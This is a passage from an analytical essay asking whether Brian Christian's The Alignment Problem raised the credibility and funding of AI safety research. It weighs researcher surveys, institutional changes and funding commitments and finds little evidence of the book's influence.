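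None of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers worked on technical robustness (keeping a system reliable when conditions change or someone tries to trick it), compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers. Nearly half of the bridging papers treated discrimination and related harms as a risk, but papers in all three rare categories were also less likely than disengaged ones to offer methods for making systems fairer. The differences over fairness were too small to be sure of in samples this size.

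Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found practical problems that neither field can solve well alone. For example, some methods that make language models less toxic also bias them against marginalised groups. Researchers could study such conflicts without agreeing on whether AI could cause human extinction.

Open models are harder to agree on. Some researchers worry that anyone can misuse a model whose inner workings are public. Others see open models as protection against a company that controls the technology and later changes its strategy. Stix and Maas had hoped that the communities could agree on norms for publishing AI research, but the disagreement over open models shows how such an agreement might break down, as they had warned.

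Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Christian's book as existing work on the intersection of the two fields, whereas CHAI had presented it as a chronicle of safety research. A single citation is weak evidence of the book's influence.

### Institutions that joined or separated the subjects

The clearest attempt to build a shared institution is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Its leader, Stuart Russell, again comes from Christian's side of the divide. Roytburg and Miller praised it as a place where the fields could meet, but noted that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. With separate tracks, both communities could attend without having to respond to each other. Roytburg and Miller proposed joint tracks with reviewers from both fields, and tests that a model passes only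 if it both resists manipulation and treats groups of people fairly.

By contrast, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, which many governments back, covered the two subjects together. Roytburg and Miller cited the first edition, from January 2025, as an example of work that largely neglects bias. This was unfair, because that edition listed bias among the risks from malfunctions, in a section next to the one on loss of control. Christian's book similarly covers both subjects.

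The criticism fits the second edition, published in February 2026, much better. Bengio and his colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do. They kept reliability and loss of control as the two kinds of malfunction and gave bias no section of its own. The narrower scope is reasonable for a report on the newest systems, but an official who relies on it for an overview of AI risk will learn much more about loss of control than about discrimination.

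The British government separated the subjects more openly. When it announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said the institute would examine everything from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to carry out cyber-attacks or to help make chemical and biological weapons. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

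A government kept its work on severe risks and dropped bias, a politically contentious subject it had once placed beside that work. This comes closest to a real case of the political worry behind the dilution claim, but it does not show that including bias had weakened the warning about catastrophe. The government had its own reasons to prefer the language of national security, and it was trying to attract AI companies at the time. The decision also gives AI ethics scholars a concrete example for the distraction claim, though the evidence would be stronger if money or staff had moved from bias to severe risks.

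The Trump administration rejected the vocabulary of both communities. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025. In March, Wired reported that new instructions for the US AI Safety Institute's outside research partners no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of them. In June the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in July its AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guidance on AI risk.

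## Whether the joined story brought credibility and money

Alignment was a small field when Christian's book came out in October 2020. Within five years, governments and large foundations were funding work on alignment or on AI's other harms, and newspapers covered both. Because the book appeared near the start of this growth, its admirers might credit it, or accounts that join fairness and alignment in general, with some of the credibility and money that followed.

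Timing alone can't show that the book brought credibility or money. A convincing case needs a change after October 2020, evidence that someone who had read the book influenced the decision behind it, and no other event that explains the change equally well. Suppose a foundation doubled its alignment grants in 2021. The case would be strong if its director wrote that the book had persuaded her, but the book would not explain the increase if she had already promised it in 2019.

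### Prizes and prominent readers

Influential people praised the book early. In June 2021 Ezra Klein, a columnist at the New York Times, interviewed Christian on his podcast and called it the best book he had read on the key technical and moral questions of AI. In November Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, named it one of five books that had inspired him that year. Christian's web page quotes both men and Jennifer Pahlka, a former US government technology official, who called the book required reading for anyone who influences policy on algorithms.

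In October 2022 the US National Academies (2022) gave Christian a $20,000 award for science communication, one of 24 awards made from 550 entries. Christian was one of four winners in the category for freelance journalists, and the $40,000 top prize went to Ben Rawlence for a book about forests and climate. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, paid for the awards.

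It is not certain which work won Christian the prize. The competition covered work published or broadcast from January 2021 to February 2022, but the American edition of *The Alignment Problem* came out in October 2020. The announcement names Rawlence's book but no work by Christian. However, Christian's web page lists the award among the book's honours. A later edition may have qualified, since CHAI noted in October 2020 that the British one was still on preorder. In any case, the committee was judging how well people communicate science, so it did not need to decide whether biased software and catastrophe have a common cause.

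The New York Times put the book first in a list of the five best books on AI in January 2024. ChatGPT had been available for fourteen months by then, and newspapers print such lists because their readers want to understand AI. The book probably benefited from public interest in AI more than it increased that interest.

Of the book's admirers, Nadella could have directed the most money. But Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, before the book came out. In March 2023, Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. Nadella's admiration for a book that joins fairness and alignment did not prevent his company from cutting staff who worked on ethics.

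The joined story may more plausibly have gained public credibility through Klein, who later wrote about catastrophic risk for a large audience. In a March 2023 column he cited a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw a 10% chance that people would fail to control advanced AI, causing extinction or something similarly severe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 162 researchers had answered that question. Klein had been interested in alignment since at least 2021, and Christian may have contributed to that interest. But by the time Klein wrote the column, the survey and ChatGPT may also have influenced him.

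The clearest sign of the book's public influence is the pause letter of March 2023, which cited it as evidence that AI poses profound risks. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, had been making grants for AI safety since 2015, so the book can't have persuaded the institute to care about AI safety. But it gave the institute a respectable work to cite, which is a modest form of credibility.

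Christian hoped for a different kind of influence. He told Hamilton (2024), in *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian*, that he wanted to give judges, doctors and policymakers a basic education in machine learning. A judge, for example, might have worked for decades before suddenly having to use risk scores. Someone could test whether the book helps by asking judges to explain what a score means before and after they read it. Regular use in university or AI safety courses would also be better evidence of influence than a prize, because students would have to engage with the argument, but no count of such courses has turned up.

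### How researchers' opinions changed

Surveys of machine-learning researchers record changes in opinion better than endorsements do. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies the future of AI, has asked them whether society should prioritise AI safety research more or less than it does now, with five possible answers from "much less" to "much more".

Grace (2022) reported the results for 2016 and 2022. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) gives a figure from the year before the book. Its respondents came from the same two conferences as those in the 2016 survey, which Zhang had also worked on. AI Impacts published its newest results in September 2026, nearly two years after collecting them. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, summarises them.

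| When researchers answered | Reported by | Respondents | Response rate | Wanted safety research prioritised more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Grace | 352 | 21% | 49% |
| September–October 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 524 | 17% | 68% |
| June–August 2022 | Grace | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| Autumn 2023 | Grace and colleagues | 2,778, of whom 1,329 answered this question | 15% | 70% |
| December 2024 | Portfolio | 1,580, after exclusions | 10% | 72% |

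Support grew by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2019, before the book came out, and by four points in the following five years.

The most useful comparison is between 2019 and the summer of 2022, because the book came out in that period, before ChatGPT was released. Support rose by one point. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of about five points in either direction, so the book could have had a small effect that these figures don't show. A large effect is unlikely, unless something else lowered support at the same time.

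ChatGPT doesn't seem to have changed these answers much either. The share rose by only one point between summer 2022 and autumn 2023, though ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two famous open letters all came out in that time.

However, the wording of the question may hide part of the change, because respondents judge priority relative to the current level, which kept changing. Someone who thinks 10% of AI research should concern safety will answer "more" when the actual figure is 1%, and again when it reaches 5%. A steady 70% could therefore mean that researchers' ambitions for the field grew along with it, or that they had always wanted it to receive much more than it did.

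Estimates of extinction risk did rise later. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 5% in both 2022 and 2023. By December 2024 the median was 10%, according to Portfolio. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds. The average rose less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. The later survey came more than four years after the book, and much more capable AI systems came out in the meantime.

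### Disputes over the surveys

AI Impacts has links to the safety community, and critics distrust its survey questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to asking people for the probability of extinction and noted AI Impacts' connection to effective altruism. If people who fear AI are more willing to answer, the results will exaggerate researchers' concern.

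Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, answered this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. She also found that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people gave a median risk estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else.

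This is a good reply to the charge that a few worried people produced the headline figure, but it doesn't settle whether a researcher who has hardly thought about the subject can give a meaningful probability. Grace and colleagues warn that small changes in wording can greatly alter such answers, and they don't treat the forecasts as a reliable guide to the future.

A survey by scholars at University College London avoided probabilities. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked an open question in June and July 2024: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They then sorted 3,718 written answers into categories:

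| Main worry | Share |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Lost jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

Four years after the book, most researchers' main worry was something other than bias, alignment or existential risk, the three main subjects of a joined account. Together, these subjects made up at most 11.5% of answers, since an answer could fall into more than one category.

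O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3% as a corrective to the safety community's concentration on speculative risks. It does show that very few researchers consider extinction the most pressing worry, but a researcher can worry most about fraud and still want more safety research. The two surveys' results also differ less than their headlines suggest. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 83% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

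Neither survey had a high response rate, and the published rates for the London one differ because people calculated them differently. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people. They report a rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, while AI Impacts reports 4%, which matches the 4,260 whose answers O'Donovan and colleagues analysed. AI Impacts' own 2023 survey had a higher rate, 15%, partly because it paid people to take part.

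### A small test of joining the subjects

Grace and colleagues also ran an experiment that came close to testing a joined account, though that was not its purpose. Their question about priorities defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, not at making it more capable. It gave four examples, including work on long-term existential risks and on making programs easier for people to interpret. Some respondents also saw a fifth example, research on finding and reducing biases in AI models.

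People who saw the fifth example should have been keener to prioritise safety research if the subject of bias lends it credibility, and less keen if bias puts researchers off. The two groups' answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations, and chance could easily produce a much larger gap. A true difference of more than about 0.14 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely, and even that would be small.

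The result is limited because both groups read a list that already mixed existential risk with less contentious work, and one added line about bias is a much weaker treatment than a hundred pages on courts and face recognition. It is still better evidence about the effect of joining the subjects than the endorsements are, because Grace and colleagues varied only whether bias was on the list. Among machine-learning researchers, they found neither the benefit that Christian's route from fairness to alignment might lead us to expect nor the harm that some safety writers fear.

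These researchers already found the courtroom part of Christian's story credible before he published it, so they may not have needed an easy introduction. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how important it was for companies and governments to manage thirteen problems carefully over the next decade. The researchers rated preventing bias in criminal justice among the five most important. They rated value alignment (making AI safe, trustworthy and consistent with human values) significantly lower than the American public did.

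The central idea of Christian's story also had considerable support by 2023. Grace and colleagues showed researchers a summary of Stuart Russell's 2014 argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for, not what they want. Of those researchers, 41% called this a very important problem and another 13% ranked it among the most important in the field. More than half thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but the researchers did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now. Russell made the argument six years before the book came out, so we can't tell from these results what Christian added to its support.

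### Which safety texts researchers liked

Vael Gates and Collin Burns tried to find out what kind of writing persuades machine-learning researchers. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (2022) describes their pilot study of 28 researchers, picked at random from those with papers at three large machine-learning conferences. Gates is also one of the sixteen CHAI researchers whose work appears in Christian's book.

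The participants read several introductions to AI safety and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. A talk by Gates and an article by the language researcher Samuel Bowman came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman and Russell. They tended to dislike an essay by Ajeya Cotra and a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, although effective altruists think highly of both writers.

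Their comments help explain the ranking. They wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and disliked philosophical arguments, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Christian's method suits these preferences well, because he interviewed about a hundred researchers and built his chapters around their work. But Gates and Burns did not test his book, which would have been far too long for their study.

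Readers of the study pointed out that liking a text is different from accepting its conclusion. Steinhardt's posts mostly argue that AI systems can change in surprising ways as they grow, and discuss risk only near the end. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn the basic arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. Another suggested asking participants how much each text had changed their minds.

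A commenter also wondered whether reputation explained the ranking, and proposed showing the same texts under different authors' names. Gates agreed that reputation mattered but doubted there was money to test it. The sample is also small. If individual ratings typically varied by 1.5 points, the average for any one text would be uncertain by about 0.6 points either way, so texts ranked next to each other could be in the wrong order.

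The commenters then argued about whether safety advocates should choose texts this way. One suggested starting with uncontroversial ideas, so that researchers might reach the case for existential risk themselves a few months later. Another found this alarming and wanted the community to select arguments because they were true, not because they were convincing. Christian's decision to put the bias chapters first raises the same difficulty. Starting with easier material is honest if each part of the argument supports the next, but readers who enjoyed the early parts may check the later ones less carefully.

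### Funding before and after the book

Funders had begun paying for both subjects well before October 2020. These are some of their larger public commitments:

| Date | Funder and purpose | Amount | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy, to found CHAI | about $5.6 million over five years | Safety |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy, to support OpenAI | $30 million over three years | Safety |
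| March 2019 | National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon, for research on fairness in AI | up to $20 million over three years | Ethics |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy, to renew its support for CHAI | about $11.4 million over five years | Safety |
| February 2023 | NSF with Open Philanthropy, for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | up to $20 million | Safety |
| November 2023 | Ten American foundations, for AI in the public interest | more than $200 million | Mostly ethics |
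| July 2025 | British government and partners, for the Alignment Project | £15 million | Safety |
| October 2025 | Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations | $500 million over five years | Mostly ethics |

The book can't have caused the three earliest commitments, though the first may have contributed to the book. Open Philanthropy paid to found CHAI in the summer when Christian began working on the book full-time, and the book describes the work of many CHAI researchers. Some of that work is much older than the centre, including Michael Littman's simulation of creatures that starved among the trees. But the grant gave Christian a group of people to interview a few miles from his desk at Berkeley.

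In January 2021, three months after CHAI celebrated the book, Open Philanthropy renewed its grant to the centre and roughly doubled its support. The book is unlikely to have been the reason. The original five-year grant was about to run out, and Open Philanthropy already knew the centre well and had been funding AI safety since before Christian began writing.

The NSF's safety programme is a slightly better candidate because it brought a government agency that had already funded work on fairness into a field that effective altruist donors had dominated. The agency invited applications only three months after ChatGPT's release, and public bodies usually take longer to plan a programme, so ChatGPT is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But Open Philanthropy helped pay for the programme and had long tried to expand this research, which is a simpler explanation than the book.

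A grant document that named *The Alignment Problem* as a reason for the funding would be much better evidence than any of these dates. No such document or funder's statement has turned up. Their absence is only slight evidence against the book's influence on funding, because officials rarely list the reading that shaped their opinions.

Foundations' pledges for work on AI's social effects rose over the same period. The $500 million pledged for Humanity AI is far larger than any safety commitment in the table, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the distraction claim about money. But the amounts are hard to compare because Humanity AI covers education, culture and work as well as subjects that would fit at FAccT, and some of its money might have gone to similar causes anyway. The table also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

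American public funding for ethics fell in 2025, while private foundations promised more. In April the NSF began cancelling grants for work on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion, so researchers who study discrimination could lose federal grants. A university that replaces a federal grant with foundation money may be no better off, and it then depends on a small number of donors.

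### Other explanations for the change

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, five months before Christian's book came out. The model could write passable prose on almost any subject, and such rapid progress gave researchers a reason to worry. A student who took up alignment in 2021 might have read Christian, tried GPT-3 or done both. GPT-3 also gave researchers a system to work on, and Cotra's 2021 proposal to practise alignment on existing systems used it as the main example.

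ChatGPT brought the subject to a wider public at the end of 2022, and it explains the later attention from governments and the press much better than Christian's book, which had already been on sale for two years. Christian told Hamilton in 2024 that governments were "waking up" to AI policy. He welcomed the new safety institutes in Britain and the United States but did not suggest that he had anything to do with them.

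In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority, as it does pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In a poll of 1,001 American voters that July, 70% agreed with the statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In a survey of 273 Harvard students the following year, about 40% agreed.

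The statement won the support of eminent scientists, and a majority of the voters polled agreed with it, although it did not mention bias or any other present harm. This is a problem for the view that the warning about catastrophe needs documented cases of unfairness to be credible. But the signatories already knew the subject, and voters can tell a pollster that preventing extinction should be a priority without giving anything up. Nobody had asked the same question before 2020, so the poll can't show how much opinion had changed.

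Philanthropic field-building probably best explains the growth of the safety community itself. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) develop the account she gave at the Stanford workshop and describe how the community's activities reinforce one another. A student finds the arguments on a forum, a careers adviser suggests a path, a prize pays for a first piece of research, and forecasts persuade other people that the work is urgent. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they can influence what those institutions do.

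This process was under way several years before the book, so its timing fits the early grants and perhaps the jump in researchers' support between 2016 and 2019. The other explanations are connected to it. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety before the extinction statement, and AI Impacts' surveys are an example of the forecasting that Ahmed and her colleagues describe.

Christian's book may have helped this process without being necessary to it. Effective altruists recommended it to beginners because it was easy to read, and some of those beginners may have gone on to work in the field. If the book had not existed, the same people could have recommended Russell's *Human Compatible* or Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk. Christian's book would then have contributed only the readers whom those books would not have persuaded, perhaps people who cared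 about discrimination and had no patience with predictions of doom.

A student group could measure this by giving Christian's book to a random half of its applicants and Russell's to the other half, then checking two years later how many in each group were working on AI safety and how many on AI ethics. If 2% of one group and 4% of the other had gone into safety, the experiment would need more than 1,100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A single university could hardly recruit that many, but a national network of student groups might over several years.
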